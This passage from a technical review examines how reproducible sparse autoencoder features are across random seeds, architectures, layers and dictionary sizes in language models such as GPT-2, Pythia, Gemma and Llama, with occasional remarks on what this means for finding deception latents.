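Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. Ideally each latent would represent one feature, giving zero loss. Suppose instead that the first latent fires for both features and outputs (1/2, 1/2), while the second never fires. The squared error is then 1/2 for each feature. No small change to just the encoder or just the decoder reduces it, and the second latent gets no training signal because it is always off.

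Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every grouping of features into shared latents that an encoder can produce, so two seeds could end in different groupings. A partial minimum is easier to escape than a true local minimum, since training might lower the loss by changing the encoder and decoder together. Resetting dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. This is consistent with the SAE having been stuck, although reactivating dead latents could lower the loss even if it had not been.

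They also found SAEs with almost no reconstruction error in which no latent pointed along a true feature, much as in the Hadamard example. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which allows only $k$ latents for each activation, because their condition for zero loss doesn't limit how many latents can combine to reconstruct one feature.

### Experiments with known features

With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Song and colleagues measured recovery by comparing a learned dictionary with the true one, using the same one-to-one cosine score they use to compare runs.

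| Setting | True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched size, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar to recovery |
| Matched size, standard ReLU | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | similar to recovery |
| Too many latents, TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents, TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the matched setting, each eight-dimensional activation was a sum of three random features with random strengths. The 50,000 samples exceed the 44,800 in the calculation above, so the theorem predicts a unique dictionary, and the TopK SAEs came close to it. The standard SAEs' score reached 0.72 during training, then fell to 0.63. This is poor, because two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.5 after the best pairing.

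Tang and colleagues found the same ordering on a larger scale, with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features with a cosine above 0.95. ReLU SAEs recovered none, and their average best cosine was 0.205.

A TopK SAE with too many latents can learn several near-copies of the same true feature. Each copy matches that feature well, but a second run may learn different copies, or copy a different feature. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. Their two scores also cover different latents. Recovery averages over the 80 best one-to-one pairs, while agreement averages over all 160 latents, including surplus ones that may match nothing well. This difference in coverage probably explains part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77. The experiment also falls just outside Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee because it has exactly twice as many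 latents as true features.

With too few latents, both scores fall because the dictionary has no room for most of the features. Even the recovery of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. In further runs of the same size, Song and colleagues got 0.74 with 20-dimensional activations, but the nearest of 800 random directions in 20 dimensions typically has a cosine above 0.6. In the same series, they sorted the true features into 100 clusters and drew each sample from a single cluster. Agreement between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67 but recovery stayed at about 0.74, so dictionaries can become more alike without becoming more accurate.

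They also varied $k$ while keeping eight of 40 true features active. Recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell sharply for smaller values and more gently for larger ones. The uniqueness theorem can't explain this peak, because the spark condition would need at least 16 dimensions and the activations had eight.

### Rare features

In language, a few concepts are very common and most are rare. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 true features into ten clusters, where cluster $i$ supplied the features for a sample with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. The number of latents that an 80-latent SAE devoted to each cluster was roughly

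$$D_i \approx 80\,\frac{p_i^{1.34}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.34}}$$

Because the exponent is above 1, rare clusters got disproportionately few latents. Allocation proportional to frequency would give the most common cluster 27 latents and the rarest 2.7. The formula gives them about 36 and 1.6, so the rarest cluster had fewer than two latents for its 80 features. Steeper frequency distributions gave exponents between 1.26 and 1.46.

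A single dictionary can therefore have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true features and 1,000 latents, the latents that fired more often matched more closely between runs. This relationship was strong with 10,000 latents but weak with 80 or 160, when the SAE could represent little beyond the most common clusters. If deception is rare in an SAE's training text, we should expect latents for deception to be among the less stable.

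It is debatable how far such simulations apply to language models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with larger sets of correlated and hierarchical features, criticises the usual synthetic experiments as "too small-scale, unstandardized, and unrealistic to be meaningful". Its own data are still sums of fixed directions, and it presents itself as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, failed in this way. They improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true features.

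### Features that share a small subspace

The spark condition also fails when many features lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated this with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength.

Across TopK SAEs trained with different seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true features. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, but the subspaces spanned by their latents were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The SAEs had recovered the shared subspace, at least approximately, but not the features in it.

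The 0.25 figure is lower than we would expect from the geometry of a plane alone. Four latents spaced evenly around a plane would be within 45 degrees of every direction in it, which is close enough to count as a match. So the latents in each run must have been too few or too bunched together to cover the plane, or pointed partly out of it.

The activations still contained information about the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues took samples in which only one unstable latent fired and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. They then clustered the remainder, and the cluster centres were closer to the 20 true features than the SAE's own latents were. The method isn't practical for a language model because it requires knowing how many features to look for. Unstable latents in GPT-2 also lie in subspaces that recur across seeds, but they caution that this doesn't prove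 that every unstable latent arises in the same way.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts whose values form a curve or surface (a manifold) in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week lie around a loop. When they moved an activation along the loop from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

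Suppose a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE covers it with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point on the circle is then a sum of at most two of them, with no negative coefficients. A second SAE might place its three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. It would reconstruct the circle equally well and as sparsely, but the cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart would be 0.5, so no latents would match. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of freedom explains some of the instability between seeds. They tested how an SAE covers a manifold, but not whether two seeds cover it differently.

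They distinguish several ways latents can cover a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and fires for every value. In shattering, each latent responds to its own stretch of the manifold. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold.

They prove that compact capture is possible if a suitable group of $k$ latents exists, the reconstruction error is small and no two latents in the dictionary are too similar. The limit on cosine similarity between latents is $1/(2k-1)$, or 1/3 for a circle in a plane. The five SAE designs they trained on Llama fell short of compact capture and showed dilution. For the years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

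Cosine similarity was also a poor guide to which latents in a dictionary belonged to the same manifold, and how latents fired together was a better guide. Comparing dictionaries latent by latent could therefore make a concept seem to have disappeared when both dictionaries covered it with different latents. If deception varied continuously from exaggeration to outright fraud, a "deception" latent might represent only part of that range, and another training run could divide the range differently.

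The training objective also influences which features can appear. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived conditions that the latents must satisfy at any local minimum of an idealised L1 loss. Suppose latent 2 has an average activation of 1 and a minimum of 0. The cosine between its decoder vector and that of latent 1 can then be at most 1 minus the lowest activation of latent 2 while latent 1 is off. If that lowest activation is at least 0.5, the two directions must be at least 60 degrees apart.

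The theory also implies that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another latent is active. Such a dictionary can't contain both a latent for lying and a latent for lying about money that fires on only some of the same texts, even if the language model represents both. SAEs trained from different seeds might then all learn the same dictionary without that pair, and their similarity would come from the training objective. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them as the data became less similar to it.

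Dorrell also shows that the idealised problem becomes convex if the dictionary is wide enough, so a poor initialisation could no longer trap training in an inferior solution. For $N$ activations this requires $N(N+1)/2$ latents, or about 500 billion for a million activations. In the limit of very wide dictionaries, each latent represents activations that all point in one direction, and the dictionary no longer groups activations into broader concepts.

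## How many features return when only the seed changes

When researchers retrain an SAE on a real language model with a new seed, the share of features that return has ranged from under 2% to 93%. The range is wide mainly because the studies used different dictionaries, training recipes and matching rules. The table gives the main results for TopK SAEs. Its percentages use a cosine threshold of 0.7, and the "strict" rule applies that threshold to the encoder vectors as well as the decoder vectors.

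| Study | Model and site | Latents | SAEs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 2 | strict | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,000 | 2 | strict | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 96 | decoder | mean reappearance 0.75; 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 8,192 | 3 | decoder, match in both other SAEs | 64%, 56% and 3% at k = 64, 128 and 256 |
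| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 16,384 | 3 | decoder; strict | under 10%; under 2% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 3 | mean cosine (PW-MCC) | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 2 | mean cosine (PW-MCC) | 0.79 |

An MLP is a block of neurons inside a layer. The other rows use the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

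The 42% is best compared with GPT-2's mean reappearance probability of 0.75, which is the share of latents expected to match in one further run. The 52% is the share that returned in at least 95% of the 95 further runs, a much harder test. The strict rule, the larger dictionary and the choice of an MLP could all contribute to the large gap between 42% and 75%.

In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so there was no large group of poor matches behind the average of 0.82. High agreement between seeds is therefore possible in a language model, at least for the decoder directions of a dictionary this size.

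### Some latents nearly always return and others almost never do

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M to see whether the missing features would turn up. After eight further runs, about 35% of latents were still unmatched. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would have remained unmatched ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$).

The latents must therefore have very different chances of returning. If that 35% never return, the other 65% must return about two thirds of the time to give an overall rate of 42%. A latent that fails to return eight times could still have a reappearance probability of up to 31%, so some of the missing latents might appear with more seeds. But Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to the number of unmatched latents, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted significantly better than one that fell to zero.

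The 96 SAEs for GPT-2 show the same division in more detail. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable, which leaves 38% in between. The mean reappearance probability across all latents was 0.75, so the middle group must average about 0.6. A safety-relevant feature from this group would pass a single replication about six times in ten, so we would learn little about it from either a pass or a failure.

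The exact percentages are less certain than they look. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported a shared fraction of 53% instead of 42% in an earlier blog post on what appears to be the same Pythia-160M experiment. In that post, adding a third seed reduced the unmatched fraction from 47% to 35%, the level that the later paper reports only after nine seeds. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference, so a gap of ten percentage points between two studies may not mean much.

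### What these experiments hold fixed

Most of these experiments keep the training text and its order fixed, so they change less than a replication by a second laboratory, which would probably also use different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists data order as another source of instability, but experiments that hold the order fixed can't measure how much it adds.

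According to the same review, often fewer than 50% of features remain the same across seeds. That estimate is fair for the strict counts in large TopK dictionaries but too low for the GPT-2 and Gemma results.

Comparing public SAEs doesn't necessarily test whether features depend on the seed, since those in Gemma Scope reportedly share one seed. A researcher who finds similar deception latents in two of them has varied the layer, size or sparsity, but not the seed.

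### Models and layers

Stability also depends on which layer the activations come from. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on three layers of each of three models. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. (The 8% comes from a separate set of results; the main experiment found 10% with the same layer and dictionary size.) In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18, where 68% of latents were stable. In Pythia-160M, stability improved between layers 4 and 7 but not after that. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in early layers, though it fell again at the last layer.

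The low figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B may be due more to the size of its dictionary than to the model. Paulo and Belrose observed that smaller models tend to share more features across seeds, but they made each dictionary 36 times as wide as the activations it reconstructed, so the largest model also had the largest dictionary. With the dictionary size fixed at 16,384 latents, Gemma-2-2B had fewer unstable features than the much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia-160M at comparable depths.

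Very small dictionaries are the most repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 latents to classify a reasoning model's sentences by type. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in another seed fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 latents to 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also had twice as many latents active at a time, so size may not explain all of the last drop.

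### The same layer with different training

The most striking disagreement in the table is over layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Lim and colleagues used 64 active latents and found that 64% of latents had a match in both other seeds. Jedryszek and Crook tried four sparsity levels from 40 to 320, and fewer than 10% of latents had a match at any of them. Both studies counted decoder cosines above 0.7 as matches, so the strict rule can't explain the gap. The average best cosine was 0.79 in the first study and at most 0.32 in the second, where chance would give nearly 0.2.

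Both groups started each encoder as a copy of the decoder and kept the decoder vectors at length 1, so neither choice explains the difference in stability. The less stable dictionary was twice as large, but doubling the size has a much smaller effect elsewhere. Too little training could also explain the difference, since SAEs can reconstruct well long before their directions agree. Both SAEs fit the description "a TopK SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M", but a feature would probably survive retraining in only one of them.

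#### Active latents

Three groups found that allowing more active latents (a higher $k$) makes TopK SAEs less repeatable. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing $k$ from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia-160M. In Pythia-70M, repeatability fell gradually between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, but at $k = 256$ almost no features returned.

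Dead latents, which never fire, cause part of that collapse. They made up 69% of the dictionary at $k = 256$ and less than 2% at the lower settings. A dead latent receives almost no training signal, so its direction depends largely on its initial value. When Lim and colleagues counted only live latents, the stable share at $k = 256$ rose from 3% to about 16%, still far below the 64% and 56% for the other two settings. Using a lower, recalibrated threshold for a match left a similar gap.

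A likely reason for the rest is that sparsity had stopped constraining the solution. The activations have only 512 dimensions, and a sum of 256 freely chosen directions can come close to almost any vector in that space. Very different dictionaries could then reconstruct the data about equally well.

#### Training length

Longer training makes more latents recur across seeds, but with diminishing returns. At $k = 64$ in Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues excluded latents that had a match in only one of the other two seeds. Among the rest, the share with a match in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

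Gerasimov and colleagues tracked their GPT-2 set-up from 10 million to 10 billion training tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then levelled off, dropping only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share was still rising slowly, which suggests that extra training mostly helps latents in the middle group.

### Are ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs?

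*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence that ordinary ReLU SAEs learn similar features from different seeds, from a comparison of two seeds at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. In the same paper, SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, rather than to reconstruct its activations, learned quite different features from each seed, so preserving the model's behaviour was not enough to determine the dictionary.

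Paulo and Belrose later compared designs directly on GPT-2. ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They suggest that the TopK rule makes training more erratic, because a tiny change in an activation can move a latent in or out of the top $k$. Gerasimov and colleagues reached the same ranking with many more seeds, again on GPT-2. Their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents at layer 7 include JumpReLU, a design in which each latent learns its own firing threshold:

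| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE but explained less of the variance. With just over 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE missed 16.7% of the variance, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE. A deception feature could be part of what the ReLU SAE missed.

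Poorer reconstruction only partly explains the stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and 76% of its latents were stable, compared with 62% for the TopK SAE. But it used nearly three times as many active latents, which makes each activation harder to interpret. The JumpReLU SAE needed only 13 more active latents to match the reconstruction of the TopK SAE with 80, and it had a third as many unstable features.

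Song and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking. Their average cosines for four of the seven designs they compared were:

| Design | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Like the standard ReLU SAE, it is trained with an L1 penalty, yet it did well on consistency across seeds both here and in Paulo and Belrose's comparison. The penalty therefore can't explain why the standard SAEs were inconsistent.

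#### Averages and thresholds

The two groups measured different things, since one averaged cosines and the other counted matches. That would matter if most cosines lay close to the threshold, but it can't account for this conflict. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the ReLU latents had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Even if every other cosine were zero, the average best cosine would be at least

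$$0.81 \times 0.95 \times 0.7 \approx 0.54$$

which is already above the 0.47 for standard SAEs on Pythia-160M. One-to-one pairing lowers an average somewhat when several latents have the same nearest neighbour, but this effect was tiny where Gerasimov and colleagues checked it. The ReLU SAEs in the two studies must really have differed in how repeatable they were.

#### Dead latents, tuning and the choice of model

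Dead and rarely firing latents probably explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues report that their standard and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had many more of these latents than their TopK and gated SAEs, and that they lowered the average. As an illustration, if live latents had an average cosine of 0.85 and dead ones 0.1, a dictionary with half its latents dead would average about 0.47, even though its live latents were very repeatable. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 can't have had many dead latents with random directions, because only 0.3% of their latents were unstable.

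Tuning may also be part of the explanation. For each design, Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest agreement between seeds. On Pythia-160M, the best standard SAE had the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have raised agreement further. The best TopK SAE was also at the edge of its range, with the smallest $k$. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the best penalty for the standard SAE was inside the range, and agreement was still only 0.57. Training length is a less likely explanation. Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion, but the extra text would explain the difference only if it helped standard SAEs far more than the others.

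Nobody has tested whether the choice of language model explains the disagreement. The three studies that favour ReLU compared the designs on GPT-2, and the one that favours TopK used Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, so a design's score can change a great deal between set-ups. Training both designs on GPT-2 and Pythia, with the same treatment of dead latents, could settle the question. Until someone does that, an SAE's architecture is poor evidence that its features would return with a different seed. Someone who relies on a deception latent would learn more by retraining that particular configuration with new seeds.

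### How often a latent fires

Features that return tend to fire more often. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fired, using the lower rate of the two latents in each pair:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
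| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

A latent that fires ten times per million tokens falls in the second row. The average there is just above the usual threshold, but the spread is so wide that the latent's counterpart could be almost identical or almost unrelated. A latent that fires only on a specific kind of deception could easily be this rare in ordinary web text.

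Among more common latents, firing frequency only weakly predicts stability. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, then compared pairs of one stable and one unstable latent. The stable latent fired more often in 61% of pairs in Pythia-70M and 49% in GPT-2, where chance would give 50%. This is consistent with the table if frequency matters mainly among rare latents, since nearly all the latents they excluded would belong in its first two rows. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, with rare latents included, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%.

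Paulo and Belrose found a more complicated pattern in their MLP dictionaries. The rarest latents had no counterpart in any other seed, and the most common had one in all eight. Between these extremes, however, many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical shared one. EleutherAI's blog post suggested feature absorption as an explanation. If a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent has taken over, different seeds might produce different exceptions. The later paper gives a reason to doubt this, because absorption tends to get worse with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves. It also reports no absorption in the MLP SAEs, though it notes that the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream.

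A latent that fires often can still be specific to one seed, and even in the rarest group some pairs matched closely. Firing frequency therefore can't replace retraining as a test of whether a latent returns under a new seed.

### What unstable features respond to

Many unstable features respond to the spelling of words. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the latents in one of their GPT-2 SAEs and kept the explanations that scored above 0.7 for accuracy. Typical explanations of unstable latents were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". Stable latents included ones for "no longer" and similar negations, words about peace and calm, and words about negative outcomes.

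The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups from the explanations alone. After seeing 50 examples from each group, without being told what the groups were, it sorted 100 new explanations with 88% accuracy.

This is mildly reassuring for safety work, since a concept like deception has more in common with "negative outcomes" than with words that begin with "Tor". But the tendency has many exceptions. Some stable latents respond to substrings, and some unstable ones have explanations such as "government-related terms". The test also used equal numbers of stable and unstable latents and left out the 38% in between. None of these seed studies reports separate figures for safety-relevant features, so we don't know whether they follow the general pattern.

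A clear explanation doesn't guarantee that a latent will return either. Paulo and Belrose found latents with accurate explanations but no counterpart in the other seed. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its closest available partner had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. Another latent, whose explanation scored 0.91, responded to definite articles and other common words in formal legal language. Its partner responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

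Paulo and Belrose picked these examples because the first explanation scored well and the second badly, so the examples show that such latents exist but not that they are typical. Most unmatched latents had low or average scores. Still, someone who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the model distinguished Supreme Court citations. Someone searching for a hidden goal could miss it in the same way.

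### How much unstable features matter to the model

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents contribute enough for their instability to matter. They switched off random sets of latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Because unstable latents fire less often and less strongly, they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. They also inserted the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. On both measures, removing even a large number of unstable latents did little harm, much less than removing far fewer stable ones.

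These are averages over ordinary text, so they can hide a feature that matters a great deal on a few inputs. For example, a latent that fires only when the model is about to deceive someone might add almost nothing to the average prediction error. The experiment shows that unstable latents contribute little to GPT-2's general performance, but it can't show whether a particular one is important when it fires.

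Some evidence also suggests that unstable latents help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that had recurred across seeds and trained it briefly, and some of its latents drifted towards less repeatable directions. Training would not be expected to produce this drift if unstable directions were only noise.

A count of shared features treats every latent equally, however little it contributes. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) instead weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation. They then calculate how to redistribute the energy of one dictionary's latents among the other's with the smallest total penalty, where moving energy between less similar latents carries a larger penalty. They compared SAEs that differed only in their seed, for four language models. Even with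 this weighting, latents with low energy accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement in the larger dictionaries.

Their method also shows how a direction can return while its role changes. Suppose one SAE has a latent that fires on all lies, and another has two latents with exactly the same direction, each of which covers half of that activity. Both of the new latents have a decoder cosine of 1 with the original. But if we measure the similarity of their activations as

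$$\rho = \frac{\overline{ab}}{\sqrt{\overline{a^2}\;\overline{b^2}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the two latents and a bar denotes the average over all inputs, each of the new latents scores only $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$ with the original. A decoder-based count would record a perfect match, yet a monitor that watched just one of the new latents would miss half of the original latent's activity.

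### A shared region without shared directions

Unstable latents aren't scattered at random through the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions they occupy with the effective rank. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

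The effective rank of vectors spread equally over $r$ axes is $r$. When the sets of stable and unstable latents were the same size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents, depending on the cutoff, and about 80% for stable ones.

Unstable latents occupy much the same region from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of one SAE's unstable latents described those of another SAE nearly as well as the second SAE's own axes did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors also worked almost as well on a new seed. These results support the idea that different seeds divide up the same part of the space in different ways, as happened with the synthetic features that shared a plane.

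However, the shared region's effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, so the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in one of these SAEs could all lie within it and still point in very different directions. That fits Lim and colleagues' finding that the latents least likely to return tend to be isolated from their neighbours. If an unstable deception latent disappeared after retraining, knowing that the region had returned would help an auditor very little in locating it. The auditor would still have to find out which combination of the new latents, if any, carried the same information.

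### A language model that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues call their comparison with a randomly initialised GPT-2 a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-scanning study in which careless statistics produced apparent signs of mental activity in a dead salmon. Most latents from the random model were unstable, but many of them had explanations that scored well.

Even a random network receives different inputs for different words, so an SAE can find directions that respond to particular words or groups of words. Those directions are easy to describe, which makes the high scores less surprising. A high score shows that a latent responds to something recognisable in the text, but it doesn't show that a second SAE would find the same latent.

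Retraining gives information that the score can't. If researchers had found a latent labelled "deception" in the random GPT-2, its label might have passed the usual test, but the latent would probably not have reappeared with another seed. Inferring that a latent is meaningless because it doesn't reappear is less reliable, since some latents in the trained model rarely return but are still useful for reconstruction. A deception latent that fails to reappear might be an accident of one run or one of several ways to describe something the model does represent.

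## What changes when the dictionary grows

A new seed gives an SAE different starting weights, but a larger dictionary also gives it room for more latents. A feature from the small dictionary may split into several narrower latents or merge with another feature into a compound latent. It may also remain unchanged while new latents appear for concepts that the small dictionary missed. A deception latent could therefore disappear from a larger dictionary even though that dictionary represents deception in more detail.

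Changing a dictionary's size changes the shape of its weight matrices, so researchers can't keep the same starting weights. Some of the differences between a small and a large dictionary would also have appeared if they had retrained the small one with a new seed. To separate the two effects, they also need to compare dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds.

### Why sparsity rewards compounds

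Leask and colleagues illustrate compounds with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

The training loss favours the nine compounds. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and lie at right angles, and a blue square produces their sum. The two simple latents each fire with strength 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. The compound latent points along the sum and fires with strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so it reconstructs the activation just as exactly with a smaller penalty. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but the compound uses only one of the $k$ latents allowed to fire, instead of two.

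Small dictionaries mostly don't have room for compound latents, which each represent one combination, such as a blue square, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 simple latents or 100 compound ones. With three colours and three shapes, the nine compound latents contain no information that the six simple ones lack. They also make some searches harder, because someone looking for "blue" would find three latents that each fire on only one blue shape.

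Compounds also complicate matching. The cosine between "blue square" and "blue" is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, so at the usual threshold of 0.7 the compound narrowly matches both "blue" and "square". A compound of three equal parts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even though it adds nothing to the three simple latents.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To see which of these changes happen in practice, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. They then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching.

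"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" classifies latents from a larger SAE by adding them to a smaller one. A latent is novel if it improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction of activations, because it carries information that SAE had missed. It is a reconstruction latent if it makes the reconstruction worse, because the SAE is then adding the same content twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper used each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with the smaller dictionary as a shortcut, and counted latents below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2) as novel.

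A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. Sometimes one latent was replaced by two narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In other groups, one latent from the larger dictionary was similar to several from the smaller one. For example, a "blue square" latent would be similar to both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

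When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary (43%) were novel. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

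Retraining alone probably explains little of this, because 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. That match rate is unusually high. In a TopK SAE where a quarter of the latents have no match under a new seed, many apparently novel latents might have appeared without any change in size.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested for compounds more directly with meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a language model's activations. They rebuilt the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each direction.

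A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

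The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from an ordinary SAE of similar size made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary share parts that a smaller dictionary represents separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully describe that latent. The meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, so the meta-latents may also combine simpler parts.

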